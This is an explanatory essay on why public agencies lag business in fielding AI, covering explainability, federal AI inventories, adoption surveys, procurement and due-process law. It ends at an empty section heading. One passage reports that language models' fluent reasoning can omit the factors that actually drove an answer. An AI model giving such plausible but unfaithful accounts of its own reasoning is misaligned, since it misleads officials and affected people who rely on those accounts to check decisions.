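# Why government agencies trail business in deploying AI: explainability and risk tolerance

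## Why an unexplained AI output is a problem for a public agency

Government agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) for back-office work such as sorting documents, and also for work that affects people directly, such as processing benefit claims or choosing whom to investigate. Putting a system into routine use commits an agency to much more than piloting it does, because officials then act on its outputs. They may have to do so without knowing how the system arrived at them. The US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) acknowledges that engineers often cannot explain why a language model gave a particular answer. If an agency stops someone's rent support because of such an output, it may be unable to check or defend its decision.

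### A rule and a score

A hypothetical housing benefit agency has for years used a database rule that sends a claim to a caseworker if the income on the form is more than 10 percent below the income the employer reported to the tax office. When a claimant complains, an administrator can open the record and compare the two figures. If the employer's figure belongs to another person with the same name, this check reveals the mistake.

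The agency then adds a model that learns from old claims instead of following rules people wrote. Engineers feed a training program thousands of claims that investigators have marked as fraudulent or honest. The program adjusts the numbers inside the model, known as weights, until the model's scores separate the two groups as well as they can. The model then gives every new claim a score from 0 to 100, and the agency flags anything above 50 for a caseworker to review. One new claim scores 62, so the agency flags it.

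An agency can have all of a model's weights in a file and still be unable to give a reason for a person's score. From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model to rank welfare recipients by their risk of fraud. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues at the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, describes how it worked. The model used 315 inputs, including age, neighbourhood, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. Its core was a set of 500 decision trees, each a chain of up to nine questions (such as "Is your gender female?") that ended in a number. Each tree corrected for the errors of the trees before it, and the model added up the 500 numbers and scaled the total to a score between 0 and 1. The city referred the top 10 percent for investigation. An engineer could follow one person through all 500 trees and confirm the arithmetic,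 but the result would be a list of 500 small additions and subtractions, none of them a reason like "your employer reported a higher income".

*Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the Washington research institute Brookings, draws the same contrast for US agencies. Administrators can trace an unexpected result from a database query step by step, but they may struggle to explain or even reproduce the grounds for an AI system's suggestion to deny a benefit or open an investigation.

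A model is a black box if the people who use or oversee it cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Whether it is one depends as much on those people as on the mathematics. The Dutch tax authorities scored applications for childcare benefit with a model that, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), awarded points for several dozen risk factors and added them up. The authorities approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to a civil servant, who could label an application fraudulent but was not told why its score was high. Part of the model was self-learning, so its workings changed over time, but the authorities could probably still have shown the points for each factor beside the total. The model was a black box to the civil servant, and this seems to be partly because of how the authorities set up the work.

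### Who needs an explanation, and what for

Explainability is the degree to which a person can get a true and usable account of why a system produced an output. What counts as usable depends on the person. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, groups audiences by their goals: developers want to debug a system, administrators to assess its compliance and capability, decision-makers to trust it to the right degree, affected people to contest it, and regulators to audit it. In the housing agency, at least five people who want different things have a stake in the claim that scored 62.

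When a model flags a claim, the caseworker has to decide whether the flag is right. To do that, they need to know which facts in the file raised the score, so they can check them against the documents. If the score rose because of three changes of address in a year, the caseworker can call the landlord. If they have only the score, they must either investigate the whole claim from scratch, which loses most of the benefit of having a model, or take the score on trust.

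The Markup's *It takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023) points out that people refused benefits need to know how the agency reached its calculation in order to appeal. The Dutch childcare case shows what happens when people can't get such information. Officials asked flagged parents for more evidence of their entitlement, but parents who tried to find out which evidence was missing often got no reply. Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros. Amnesty International found that for years they had no real chance of proving their innocence. The affair brought down the Dutch cabinet in January 2021.

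A claimant also needs a lawful reason. "Tenants who move often commit fraud more often" might accurately explain the 62, but it would not be a lawful ground for refusing this tenant. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) makes this point about the notices that California counties send to applicants for food assistance. The notice is often the only justification an applicant sees, so it has to set out the legal basis of the decision. When Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla used formal logic to check such explanations against the eligibility rules, they found legal violations in explanations that looked reasonable and complete to a human reader. A failed check meant that the explanation did not justify the decision, though the decision itself could still have been correct.

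The official who approves the system is responsible for whatever risk remains once the model is running on every claim. An explanation of one score is of little use to this official, who needs to know which kinds of claim the model gets wrong, how often, what then happens to the people concerned, and where the model should not be used at all. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes that last item as one of its four principles. Under this principle, called "knowledge limits", a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

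An outside auditor comes in later and works from records that show which version of the model was running, what data the engineers trained it on, and who chose 50 as the threshold and why. With good records, the auditor can reproduce the output of 62 a year later. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes that auditors and regulators often require formality and rigour that can conflict with the simplicity end users look for.

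Finally, a judge may have to rule on the refusal and decide whether the reasons the agency gives are legally adequate and whether they are the reasons it acted on.

No single document is likely to serve all five. Phillips and colleagues note that a detailed account may describe the system's processing accurately but be useless to a lay reader, while a short, clear one leaves out much of that processing. They compare this to a neuroscientist explaining the same finding to a colleague, a student and their own parents. Research on affected people has begun to focus on what they want to know. *Information That Matters* (2024) reports a study in which people who could be subject to algorithmic decisions asked their own questions about a system and received answers to those instead of a ready-made explanation.

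### One score, the whole model and the average

A request for "an explanation" of a model can refer to one output or to the whole model. Explaining one output means accounting for the score on a particular claim, for example by showing that the tenant moved three times last year and would have scored 41 without those moves. Explaining the whole model means describing which inputs generally raise scores, by how much and for whom.

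Rotterdam provides an example of a whole-model explanation. To see how gender affected the scores, Braun and colleagues made two copies of the records the city had used to train the model, set everyone in one copy to male and everyone in the other to female, and scored both. They ran similar tests on all 315 inputs and found that the model scored women, parents, young people and people short of money as riskier. These findings are valuable to a city council or an auditor, but a woman who learned of them would still not know why the model had ranked her in the top tenth.

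An agency can measure how well a model works on average without looking inside it, but that evidence doesn't explain individual decisions. Suppose the housing agency investigates 1,000 flagged claims and finds fraud in 300 of them, when 1,000 claims picked at random would have yielded 100. Tripling the rate of discovery is a fair argument for using the model to decide where investigators look first. But the model has also flagged 700 honest claimants, and its average performance doesn't tell them why they were flagged, so they have nothing to respond to. In an internal evaluation, Rotterdam found its model only 50 percent more accurate than random selection, a much smaller improvement than in this invented example.

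Good explanations do not make up for bad performance. For many years, Dutch municipalities scored benefit recipients with a fraud scorecard, a spreadsheet of risk factors and fixed weights. Anyone with the spreadsheet could see exactly how it calculated a score. Officials used it on hundreds of thousands of people, but the weights had no scientific backing, as Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* revealed.

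Researchers and official frameworks distinguish between these properties, but not always in the same way. Researchers mostly use "interpretability" for the study of how a model's inner workings and behaviour produce its outputs, and "explainability" for what a person can be told as a result. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, uses "transparency" for what happened in a system, "explainability" for how it reached a decision, and "interpretability" for why, including what the output means to the user. It separately covers validity and reliability, meaning whether the system does its job accurately and consistently. A vendor who promises an agency "explainable AI" could mean any of these.

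### Why a convincing explanation can be false

Suppose the housing agency now buys an add-on that attaches a one-sentence explanation to each score. Next to the score of 62, the caseworker reads that declared income is lower than the employer's record. The caseworker checks and finds a real gap of 4 percent, too small to trigger the old database rule. The explanation is accurate and sounds relevant, but the gap may have had almost no effect on the score, which might have come mainly from the claimant's postcode. The caseworker has confirmed a fact about the file without learning why the model flagged the claim.

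Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what actually produced an AI output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation, and shows how an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Developers can train a second program to explain a model's outputs by giving it explanations written by humans. The program learns to produce reasons that people would accept, but nothing in its training ties those reasons to the model's calculation. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, arguably worse than none, because a judge who gets no explanation at least knows that one is lacking.

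The problem is more acute with language models because they write fluent reasoning unprompted. *State over Tokens* (2025) reviews experiments in which that reasoning left out factors that had affected the answer. The text can give a valid argument for a conclusion the model reached in a different way, and because it sounds rational, it can increase readers' trust without justifying it.

Readers cannot tell whether an explanation reflects how the model reached its output just by reading it more carefully. They would have to compare it with the model's internal calculation, which they do not have in any form they can use. Researchers have to rely on indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and can disagree from one task or model to the next. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) therefore still describes measuring an explanation's faithfulness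 to the model's calculation as an open problem.

Human officials may be no better at explaining their decisions. Phillips and colleagues reviewed the psychological research and concluded that people's accounts of their own decisions are largely unreliable. In studies of "choice blindness", participants misremembered what they had chosen and gave reasons for selections they had never made. It is therefore unfair to fault a model for lacking self-knowledge that caseworkers also lack. But a claimant still needs stated grounds that can be tested against the facts and the law, whoever or whatever made the decision, and a caseworker can at least be made to state some and answer questions about them.

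### Two claims about why agencies hold back

Agencies are slower to use AI for decisions about people's rights, money or safety than to experiment with it. Two explanations are common.

One problem is that missing explanations keep agencies from fielding AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* makes a similar argument in calling for more research on how models work. It cites a warning from the National Security Commission on AI, a bipartisan body that reported in 2021, that AI systems which seem unreliable or unpredictable will "stall out" because leaders will not adopt them and operators will mistrust them. However, the warning is about unreliability, and a model can be reliable without being explainable, so it does not settle whether opacity alone stops an agency.

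The other claim is that agencies have a lower risk tolerance than companies, meaning that they will accept only a smaller chance of harm, or less severe harm, for the same benefit. Brookings interviewed current and former technologists from eight federal agencies and described a historically risk-averse, hierarchical environment where even talented staff may fall back on conventional methods unless a superior openly supports experiments. This is evidence that agencies are cautious, but not that they are more cautious than companies.

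The two claims lead to different expectations about what would happen if engineers gave the housing agency a faithful, readable account of every score. The agency should go ahead if missing explanations were the obstacle, but its director might still refuse if the obstacle were low risk tolerance, because being able to explain a wrongly stopped payment doesn't reduce the damage to the family or make it look much better in the newspapers. Both claims could also be partly right, since a good explanation may reduce the risk to a level the director will accept.

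Rotterdam's experience suggests that opacity alone does not decide whether an agency will use a model. The city used one for about four years even though its workings could not be read as reasons for its output. The city says it stopped because internal assessments had found bias that it could not remove. Explainability and risk tolerance are also not the only possible causes of slow government adoption. Brookings also lists a shortage of technical staff, procurement and funding problems, and low public trust. Better explanations of a model's output would do little about the staff shortage or the procurement and funding problems.

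## How far government use of AI trails business, and what slows it

Both explanations depend on government trailing business, which the figures only partly support. Public employees in the United States are about as likely as private ones to use AI at work, though fewer use it often. Most of the AI projects that federal agencies report have not reached routine use, but the main business surveys do not track individual projects, so it is hard to tell whether companies do better.

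### What the federal inventories count

US federal agencies must publish a list of their AI uses every year, called a use case inventory. The Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) divides these uses into four stages: pre-deployment, while an agency is developing or buying the system; pilot, while it runs as a limited test; deployed; and retired. A fielded system, meaning one in routine operational use, is in the deployed stage.

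Brookings counted 710 uses in the 2023 inventories and more than 3,600 in the 2025 ones, while the number of agencies reporting rose from 21 to 41. Nearly 60 percent of the 2025 uses whose stage is known were still in pilot or pre-deployment. Agencies labelled 445 uses, or 12.3 percent, as high-impact, the federal term for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 215 of them, according to GovExec (2026). These include a tool that summarises clinical data and a voice bot for call centres, so the label also covers tools that do not themselves grant or refuse anything.

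The fivefold growth partly reflects changes in reporting. When FedScoop asked whether it came from better reporting or from new uses, the Brookings analyst Valerie Wirtschafter said, "It's probably both and also NASA." The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, counted 18 uses at NASA in 2024 and 79 at the Department of Energy. In 2025 they listed 425 and 340, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*. ExecutiveGov puts the government-wide total for 2024 at roughly 2,133, so these two agencies account for more than two-fifths of the following year's increase. Both had reported fewer uses in 2024 than in 2023, which their officials attributed to clearer guidance on what counted as research, according to GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025). These swings at two science agencies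 are weak evidence of how willing a benefits office is to rely on AI.

The lists also leave a lot out. The Defense Department and some intelligence agencies are exempt, and no agency has to report national security or research uses. In 2025 OMB created a separate category for widely used commercial tools so that agencies could focus on describing more specialised ones. A chatbot that thousands of officials use daily may therefore be less visible than a small experimental model. On the other hand, federal employees told Brookings that some agencies had listed statistical programming languages such as R as AI uses, sometimes more than once. A GAO review of the fiscal year 2022 inventories found that only five of 20 agencies had given complete information on every use, and that two had included things they later decided were not AI.

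The high-impact share needs particular caution because it fell from 16.5 percent in 2024 while the number of such uses rose from 351. Under the Biden administration, agencies had to flag AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome. The Trump administration narrowed this to AI that is the principal basis for an outcome. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found that 32 had lost their high-impact label, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice.

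Offices also read the new definition differently. Within the Department of Homeland Security, Immigration and Customs Enforcement decided that a use was not high-impact if its output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection kept the label on uses even while noting that their output was not the sole basis. In September 2026 an inspector general told the Small Business Administration that it also needed better classifications (Bracken, 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*). A fraud score that an investigator weighs along with other evidence could be classified either way, so the 12.3 percent figure probably understates the share of federal AI used in consequential decisions.

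Agencies' projects using generative AI, the kind that writes text or produces images, are even younger, according to GAO's count. Across 11 agencies, generative AI uses rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, while AI uses of all kinds rose from 571 to 1,110. More than half of the 282 had not reached testing. For 84 of them, the agency had written down a need and some requirements, and another 75 were being bought or built. The remaining 123 included systems in testing, in operation and already retired. About 61 percent of the 282 were for internal support, such as improving written communications, finding information and summarising reports.

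US states seem to show a similar pattern. Code for America's *Government AI Landscape Assessment* (2026) found that they were moving quickly on governance and experiments, but more slowly on scaling up and measuring results.

### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The rate was 19.8 percent in early May 2026, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and 24.6 percent by early October, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by the consultancy Kent Applied. The rate was much higher among firms with at least 250 employees, averaging 40.7 percent over the six rounds to early October, as Willison (2026) calculated from the same survey in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*.

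These figures cannot be compared directly with older ones because the bureau changed its question in November 2025. It had asked about AI "in producing goods or services" and now asks about AI in any business function, including office work such as marketing and accounts. About 12 percent of large firms answered yes in September 2025, and about 30 percent did by February 2026. Much of that jump must come from the new wording. The bureau changed the question again on October 19, 2026, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" because of an executive order, so the next figures may shift even if firms' use of AI does not.

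Other surveys give much higher rates. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of firms used AI. The investor Nathan Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, reports two more estimates. In a McKinsey survey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function, but more than a third of respondents worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. The payments company Ramp found that 55.9 percent of the businesses in its data paid for an AI product in September 2026. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes the Ramp figure as more than half of all businesses, although Ramp's data cover only the transactions in its own sample.

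Estimates of the share of businesses using AI range from a quarter to nine-tenths, depending on who is surveyed and what counts as use. The share also depends on whether firms are weighted by employment. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, an analysis of Census Bureau data for November 2025 to January 2026, found that 18 percent of firms used AI, but that those firms employed 32 percent of the workforce covered. None of these rates is comparable with the federal figures, because a firm counts as an adopter if it uses AI once, for anything. By that test, most of the 41 agencies in the 2025 inventory would presumably count as adopters too, and government would be far ahead of business.

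Companies have not finished adopting AI either, and their use of it is often shallow. In the Census data, 57 percent of firms that had adopted AI used it in three or fewer business functions. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years, and their own use of AI averaged an hour and a half a week.

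### Public and private employees

The polling company Gallup provides the closest to a like-for-like comparison, because it asks employees in both sectors the same questions. Makridis reports in *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector* that 43 percent of public-sector employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the last quarter of 2025, compared with 41 percent in the private sector. The public-sector figure was only 17 percent in mid-2023. Frequent use, meaning at least several times a week, was still lower in the public sector in late 2025, at 21 percent compared with 25 percent in the private sector.

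Makridis points out that the private sector has a lower concentration of office jobs, and office workers use AI most. A comparison with the whole private sector therefore favors government. For an agency that processes claims, an insurer is probably a fairer comparison than a shop. In Gallup's 2025 figures, total use was 77 percent in technology, 64 percent in finance and 62 percent in professional services, but between 41 and 43 percent in government or public policy, close to the levels in manufacturing and healthcare. The civil service thus keeps pace with the private sector as a whole but trails the industries whose work most resembles its own by about 20 percentage points.

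Other surveys of public employees differ widely on how many use AI. The Hoover Institution found that one in four used generative AI for work tasks and one in six did so at least weekly, and concluded that government trails the private sector. ITIF's *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (2026) reports much higher use, based on a Google-sponsored survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries. Only 18 percent of them thought governments were using AI effectively.

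InnovateUS, which trains public employees, surveyed more than 106,000 people about to start its courses and found that 51 percent had never used generative AI (Blake, 2026, *51% of Public Workers New to AI, InnovateUS Reports*). People who sign up for an introductory course are likely to be less experienced than their colleagues, so the survey may understate use. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with 70 percent, and some of the difference must come from what each survey counted as AI and as use.

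Gallup found that the public and private sectors differed more in how they managed AI than in how much employees used it. Among private employees, 53 percent said their organisation had a clear AI strategy, compared with 37 percent of public employees. In public organisations that had adopted AI, 65 percent of employees with strongly supportive managers used it frequently, compared with 37 percent of those without such support. In private organisations that had done so, both figures were higher, at 80 and 44 percent. Supportive managers may encourage use, or they may be more common in teams whose work suits AI.

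### Trying AI and relying on it

Government employees can use AI widely even while their agencies are slow to deploy it. An official who shortens a memo with a chatbot has tried AI, but the agency does not yet depend on it. Reboot Democracy's *From Curiosity to Capability* describes a child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria who had no training in AI and used ChatGPT to help with a court report. The worker entered confidential details about the family and missed that the chatbot had played down signs of danger. AI became part of a consequential decision even though the agency had not deployed a system for that purpose.

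Agencies lag business only slightly, if at all, in trying AI. The evidence that they lag in relying on it is mostly the federal finding that nearly 60 percent of uses are at an early stage. That share is less worrying than it sounds because the federal list grew by 69 percent between 2024 and 2025, and at that rate about 41 in every 100 entries are less than a year old. If growth continued at that pace, every project took 18 months to field, and none failed or retired, around 55 percent of the list would be in pilot or pre-deployment at any given moment. Brookings itself reads the figure as a sign of rapid growth.

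We would need to know the share of business pilots that reach production to show that agencies get stuck where companies do not, and the large surveys do not measure it. A firm can truthfully answer yes to the Census Bureau's question whether it ran a two-week trial or has run its whole call centre on AI for a year, and Ramp records only that a firm paid for an AI product. Most adopters use AI in a limited number of functions, which suggests that companies have trouble spreading it too, but this does not show how many of their pilots reach production.

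Surveys by companies that sell to government claim to measure deployment, but their results differ widely. The software firm Euna Solutions surveyed 58 public-sector finance and operations leaders. According to BriefGlance's *Euna Solutions Report Reveals Public Sector AI Adoption Lagging Despite High Interest*, 57 percent of agencies were exploring AI, 16 percent were piloting it and 1.6 percent, which in a sample this small is one person, had deployed it broadly. In another survey, summarised in BriefGlance's *Public Sector AI Adoption Matures as Agencies Embed AI in Core Operations*, 37 percent of US public-sector workers said their agencies had advanced AI integration in mission-critical processes. It would be unwise to rely on either survey.

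The federal data do not settle whether high-impact uses in particular are delayed. Sixty percent of uses are at an early stage and 12.3 percent are high-impact, but these figures do not show how much the two groups overlap. The low high-impact share does not prove reluctance either, since a full list of an insurer's AI uses would probably also consist mostly of office work. Agencies have fielded high-impact systems, most of them without reporting all the required information about safeguards. This fits poorly with the idea that agencies generally hold back until they can account for every output.

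On a cautious reading, agencies experiment with AI about as much as businesses do, but they use it less intensively than comparable office industries and have not yet deployed most of the AI uses they list. No available comparison shows whether they trail companies specifically in using AI for consequential decisions, though this is plausible and many people who work on the subject assume it.

### Staff, contracts, money and data

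A shortage of AI expertise may be one reason agencies are slow to move from pilots to routine use. Since 2016 the federal government has posted more than 56,000 technical job listings, and Brookings found that just under 3 percent explicitly mentioned AI skills. The share rose to about 8 percent in 2024, helped by a hiring drive under the Biden administration. From the start of 2025 until Brookings published its report in April 2026, the government posted only 160 listings for full-time roles that required AI expertise. It also cut its workforce in early 2025, when many recent recruits were still on probation and easy to dismiss.

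Makridis cites data from the labour-market firm Lightcast in which fewer than 0.3 percent of public-sector job postings relate to AI, compared with just under 2 percent of postings overall. A gap this large probably reflects a real difference in AI staffing, although job postings are an imperfect guide to who works somewhere.

All five agencies interviewed for GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reported too little access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers. VA officials buying a system to speed up benefits decisions struggled to set criteria for choosing a vendor because they lacked the technical knowledge to judge the bids. An agency without that knowledge can't specify what sort of explanation it wants from a model or test whether the vendor has delivered it.

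Purchasing also slows agencies down. Senior VA leaders told GAO that a contract under the standard federal purchasing rules can take two years to award, with up to a year for approvals. They said this keeps many agencies from moving more quickly from pilot to production, and that the technology is no longer innovative by the time the contract is awarded.

Agencies can save time by ordering through an existing contract, but doing so can limit what they can require of the vendor. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used an existing contract to order a tool that helps communities plan for disasters, and its officials could not require the vendor to test it further after the award. For another system, which assesses damage from images, the agency had not obtained the data rights it needed to share the results with federal and state partners.

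Brookings found that in-house development and contracting are about equally common among projects not yet deployed, but that contractors had a part in 72 percent of deployed ones. Agencies may be able to build a prototype themselves but need a vendor to turn it into a working service, in which case slow procurement would hold projects up at the stage where pilots stall. Brookings also offers another possible explanation, that newer projects rely more on in-house staff because agencies have become more capable. The figures cover fewer than half of all uses, since agencies gave no development details for the rest.

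Security approval adds to the delay. Officials at VA, NASA and the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, told GAO they had waited for commercial generative AI products to get through FedRAMP, the federal programme that authorises cloud services. The Paperwork Reduction Act can also require six to nine months of notice and approval before an agency surveys the public, which makes it harder to use users' feedback to improve a system.

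Federal agencies also have to start budgeting for AI a year and a half before the fiscal year, so they must forecast the cost of tools that may not exist yet. The Technology Modernization Fund was supposed to offer more flexible money and has backed more than 60 projects across 34 agencies. But applicants have to submit detailed multiyear plans and are generally expected to repay the award from later savings or appropriations. Brookings suggests that uncertainty about repayment may deter some leaders from applying.

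Problems with data often start before a model is involved. In *Responsible AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, Nikiforova, Lnenicka and colleagues (2025) reviewed 43 studies, had 21 experts check the results, and identified 13 data-related challenges to responsible adoption, including poor data quality, inadequate infrastructure and weak governance. Many governments keep their records in separate systems with inconsistent standards, which Nikiforova and colleagues say also undermines explainability. If the housing agency from the earlier example cannot say which database an income figure came from, even a perfect account of how the model used the figure will not tell the claimant whether the figure is right.

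The evidence that public distrust slows government use of AI is weaker. About half of Americans are more concerned than excited about the growing role of AI, up from 37 percent four years earlier, according to Pew Research Center survey data cited by Brookings. Only 17 percent expect AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next two decades. These figures measure opinion and don't show that any agency shelved a project because of it. Companies also serve this sceptical public, so distrust alone may not explain why agencies trail them.

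### Where explainability ranks

For its generative AI report, GAO asked officials at 12 agencies about the challenges they faced. Only a few agencies mentioned a lack of transparency.

| Challenge reported to GAO | Agencies (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Complying with existing federal policy | 10 |
| Getting technical resources, such as computing power | 8 |
| Funding | 7 |
| Hiring and training AI staff | 6 |
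| Keeping rules on appropriate use up to date | 6 |
| Bias and unreliable output | 5 |
| Data security rules that may block research | 5 |
| Delays in buying tools because of security authorisation | 3 |
| Lack of transparency in inputs and outputs | 2 |

Officials at NASA and the Defense Department, the two agencies in the last row, said that some users don't understand how a system produces its results and can feel falsely certain about them, which could lead them to rely on the system too much. But Defense officials also said that unclear origins can reduce users' confidence in the output.

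Other sources also leave explainability off their main lists of obstacles. GAO's report on acquisitions groups the problems at its five agencies into six areas: experts, data and intellectual property rights, slow contracting, requirements, testing, and price. Brookings says opacity makes audits harder, but leaves it out of its summary of what slows adoption. The Euna survey, which may be weaker evidence, lists data security, missing guidance, legacy systems, and limited staff.

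The rankings are good evidence that explanation is not what holds back everyday generative AI in government, but rather weak evidence about fraud scores or benefit decisions. Most of the generative AI uses that GAO counted were for internal support, where no citizen is waiting for an explanation. The person who asks a tool to draft an email can read the draft and fix it. Explainability matters more for systems that score people, and GAO's questions to the 12 agencies were not about those. Likewise, officials who talk to auditors about acquisitions will mostly mention problems with acquisitions.

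### The case for training

In *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, Gomes (2026) argues instead, based on two Brazilian offices, that the main obstacle is lack of training. The first office handles disciplinary cases for the health department of the Federal District, around Brasília. Many of its staff had trained in health care but had to write legal documents, and they were not using free AI tools that anyone could open in a browser.

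Gomes designed a 20-hour course on how language models work, how to write instructions for them, which tools suit which documents, and how to protect confidential data. Staff continued to use the free versions. Average processing time fell by 18.2 percent in 2024, from almost 18 days to a little under 15. It fell by 50 percent in 2025 in a second office, at the economic development department, where people reviewed every AI-assisted draft before it went out.

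The design can't show that training caused these large improvements, because Gomes compares each office with its own earlier record. The health office's baseline year was also unusual. An emergency batch of cases produced 17 percent of the year's rulings in August 2023 alone, and the government formally created the advisory office that handles such cases only that October. A team might well get faster in its first full year without any AI.

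Gomes also devised the method, served as the instructor, managed both offices and signed the report that supplies the first set of figures. The paper, to its credit, discloses all of this. The work consisted of drafting documents for a person to check, so even if the conclusion holds there, it may not hold for a model that ranks claimants.

Evidence from the United States suggests the same but has similar weaknesses. After Pennsylvania trained 175 state employees to use ChatGPT, they reported saving an average of 95 minutes on the days they used it. That figure is self-reported, and InnovateUS, which cites it, provides training. Perhaps more telling, 19 percent of the non-users in InnovateUS's survey did not know whether they were allowed to use AI at work. Better explanation methods would not resolve that uncertainty, but a short memo from a manager could.

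### Why a stated barrier may not be a cause

When officials name an obstacle, they describe the part of the process they can see, such as contracts for a contracting officer or budgets for a budget officer. Some obstacles are also easier to name than others. Officials can cite a lack of funding without committing anyone to anything, but they are unlikely to tell an auditor that their director fears bad press, even if it is true. *The federal employee survey should reveal what is really driving AI resistance*, a 2026 commentary at Federal News Network, urges managers to find out what employees are resisting before calling them resistant.

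Agencies also meet obstacles in sequence. A project that ends because it lacks a data scientist never reaches the stage where a lawyer asks how the agency would justify a refusal. More than half of GAO's generative AI uses had not reached testing, so their managers would naturally report the problems of getting started. If agencies solved those problems, explainability could rank higher among the reported obstacles even if the models stayed the same.

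The categories also overlap. Brookings argues that opaque systems make technical staff more important, because someone has to work out what the model is doing. An agency that reports a shortage of experts may therefore be short of them because its systems are hard to explain. The most common complaint in GAO's list, "complying with existing federal policy", is also broad, with examples that include cybersecurity, privacy and purchasing rules.

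A better test would follow individual projects and record why each one stopped, or compare similar agencies of which only one had a given problem. Without that evidence, one can still check whether an obstacle affects government more than business, since an obstacle that affects both equally can't explain the gap. Federal purchasing rules and the long budget cycle do affect government more, and the job postings suggest that the shortage of AI staff does too. It isn't obvious that public distrust of AI does. Whether explainability does depends on what agencies owe the people they make decisions about. Companies buy many of the same opaque models, so opacity can slow government more only if agencies need reasons that companies can do without.

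## The legal duty to give reasons

A company in the United States can usually turn away a customer or dismiss an employee without giving a reason, as long as its motive is legal, but a government agency usually cannot. Statutes require agencies to justify their decisions, and the Constitution requires a fair procedure before the government takes away a person's liberty or property, which can include a benefit or a public job. These duties long predate machine learning, but they determine what an agency must produce when someone challenges a model's score.

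### Reasoned decisions

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 governs how federal agencies make decisions, and the states have similar laws. The Act lets courts set aside an agency's action if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court explained that an agency must examine the relevant data and connect the facts it found to the choice it made. An agency fails this test if, for example, it ignores an important part of the problem or offers an explanation that contradicts its own evidence.

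A 2020 case about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, is a typical example, although it did not involve AI. The federal health secretary had let Arkansas require some recipients to work to keep their coverage. An appeals court struck down the approval because the secretary had failed to account for people losing coverage, according to the American Hospital Association's *Appeals court rejects Arkansas Medicaid work requirements* (2020). An agency that relied on a model for such a decision would also have to show that it had considered the loss of coverage.

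Courts also judge an agency's decision by the reasons the agency relied on at the time. Its lawyers cannot defend the decision with a new reason later, a rule that dates to *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). Judges rarely investigate what officials were thinking, but they sometimes reject a stated reason when the record shows it was a pretext. The Supreme Court did so in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), where it found the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census contrived.

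The law thus requires something like faithfulness to the agency's decision rather than to the model's calculation. If the housing agency uses its fraud score only to choose which files to open, and then refuses a claim because a payslip is forged, it can give a true and complete reason without knowing anything about the model. But it has to defend the score if that is why it refuses the claim.

### Due process and the fraud flag

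The Supreme Court set out the main test for a fair procedure in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about a man whose disability payments the government had stopped without a prior hearing. Courts weigh three factors:

1. the private interest that the government's action affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of that interest, and how much additional safeguards would reduce the risk;
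3. the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

Eldridge lost, partly because he could get a full hearing after the payments stopped. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the court had required a city to hold a hearing before cutting off welfare, because recipients might have nothing else to live on.

In the housing example, a score of 62 that only sends the file to a caseworker takes nothing away from the tenant, who would probably have no due process claim at that point. If the agency instead suspends rent support for everyone who scores above 50 until they prove their innocence, the private interest is large, since a tenant could be evicted while waiting for an appeal. The risk of error is also large, because 700 of every 1,000 flagged claimants are honest. If a letter listing the suspicious facts, with a week to respond, let half of the honest claimants clear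 up the mistake, it would prevent 350 wrongful suspensions. The agency would have to send 1,000 letters, use some staff time and pay 300 fraudulent claimants for an extra week. A court would very likely require the letter.

The balance changes if caseworkers check every flag before the agency suspends anything. If they catch all but 20 of the 700 mistakes, an explanation of the score can prevent at most 20 more. Under *Mathews*, how much explanation an agency owes depends on how often it makes mistakes and what other checks it uses to catch them. An agency could lawfully use a model it can't explain if its other checks were good enough, and a model that anyone can read would not by itself make the agency's process lawful.

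### What courts did when agencies could not explain a score

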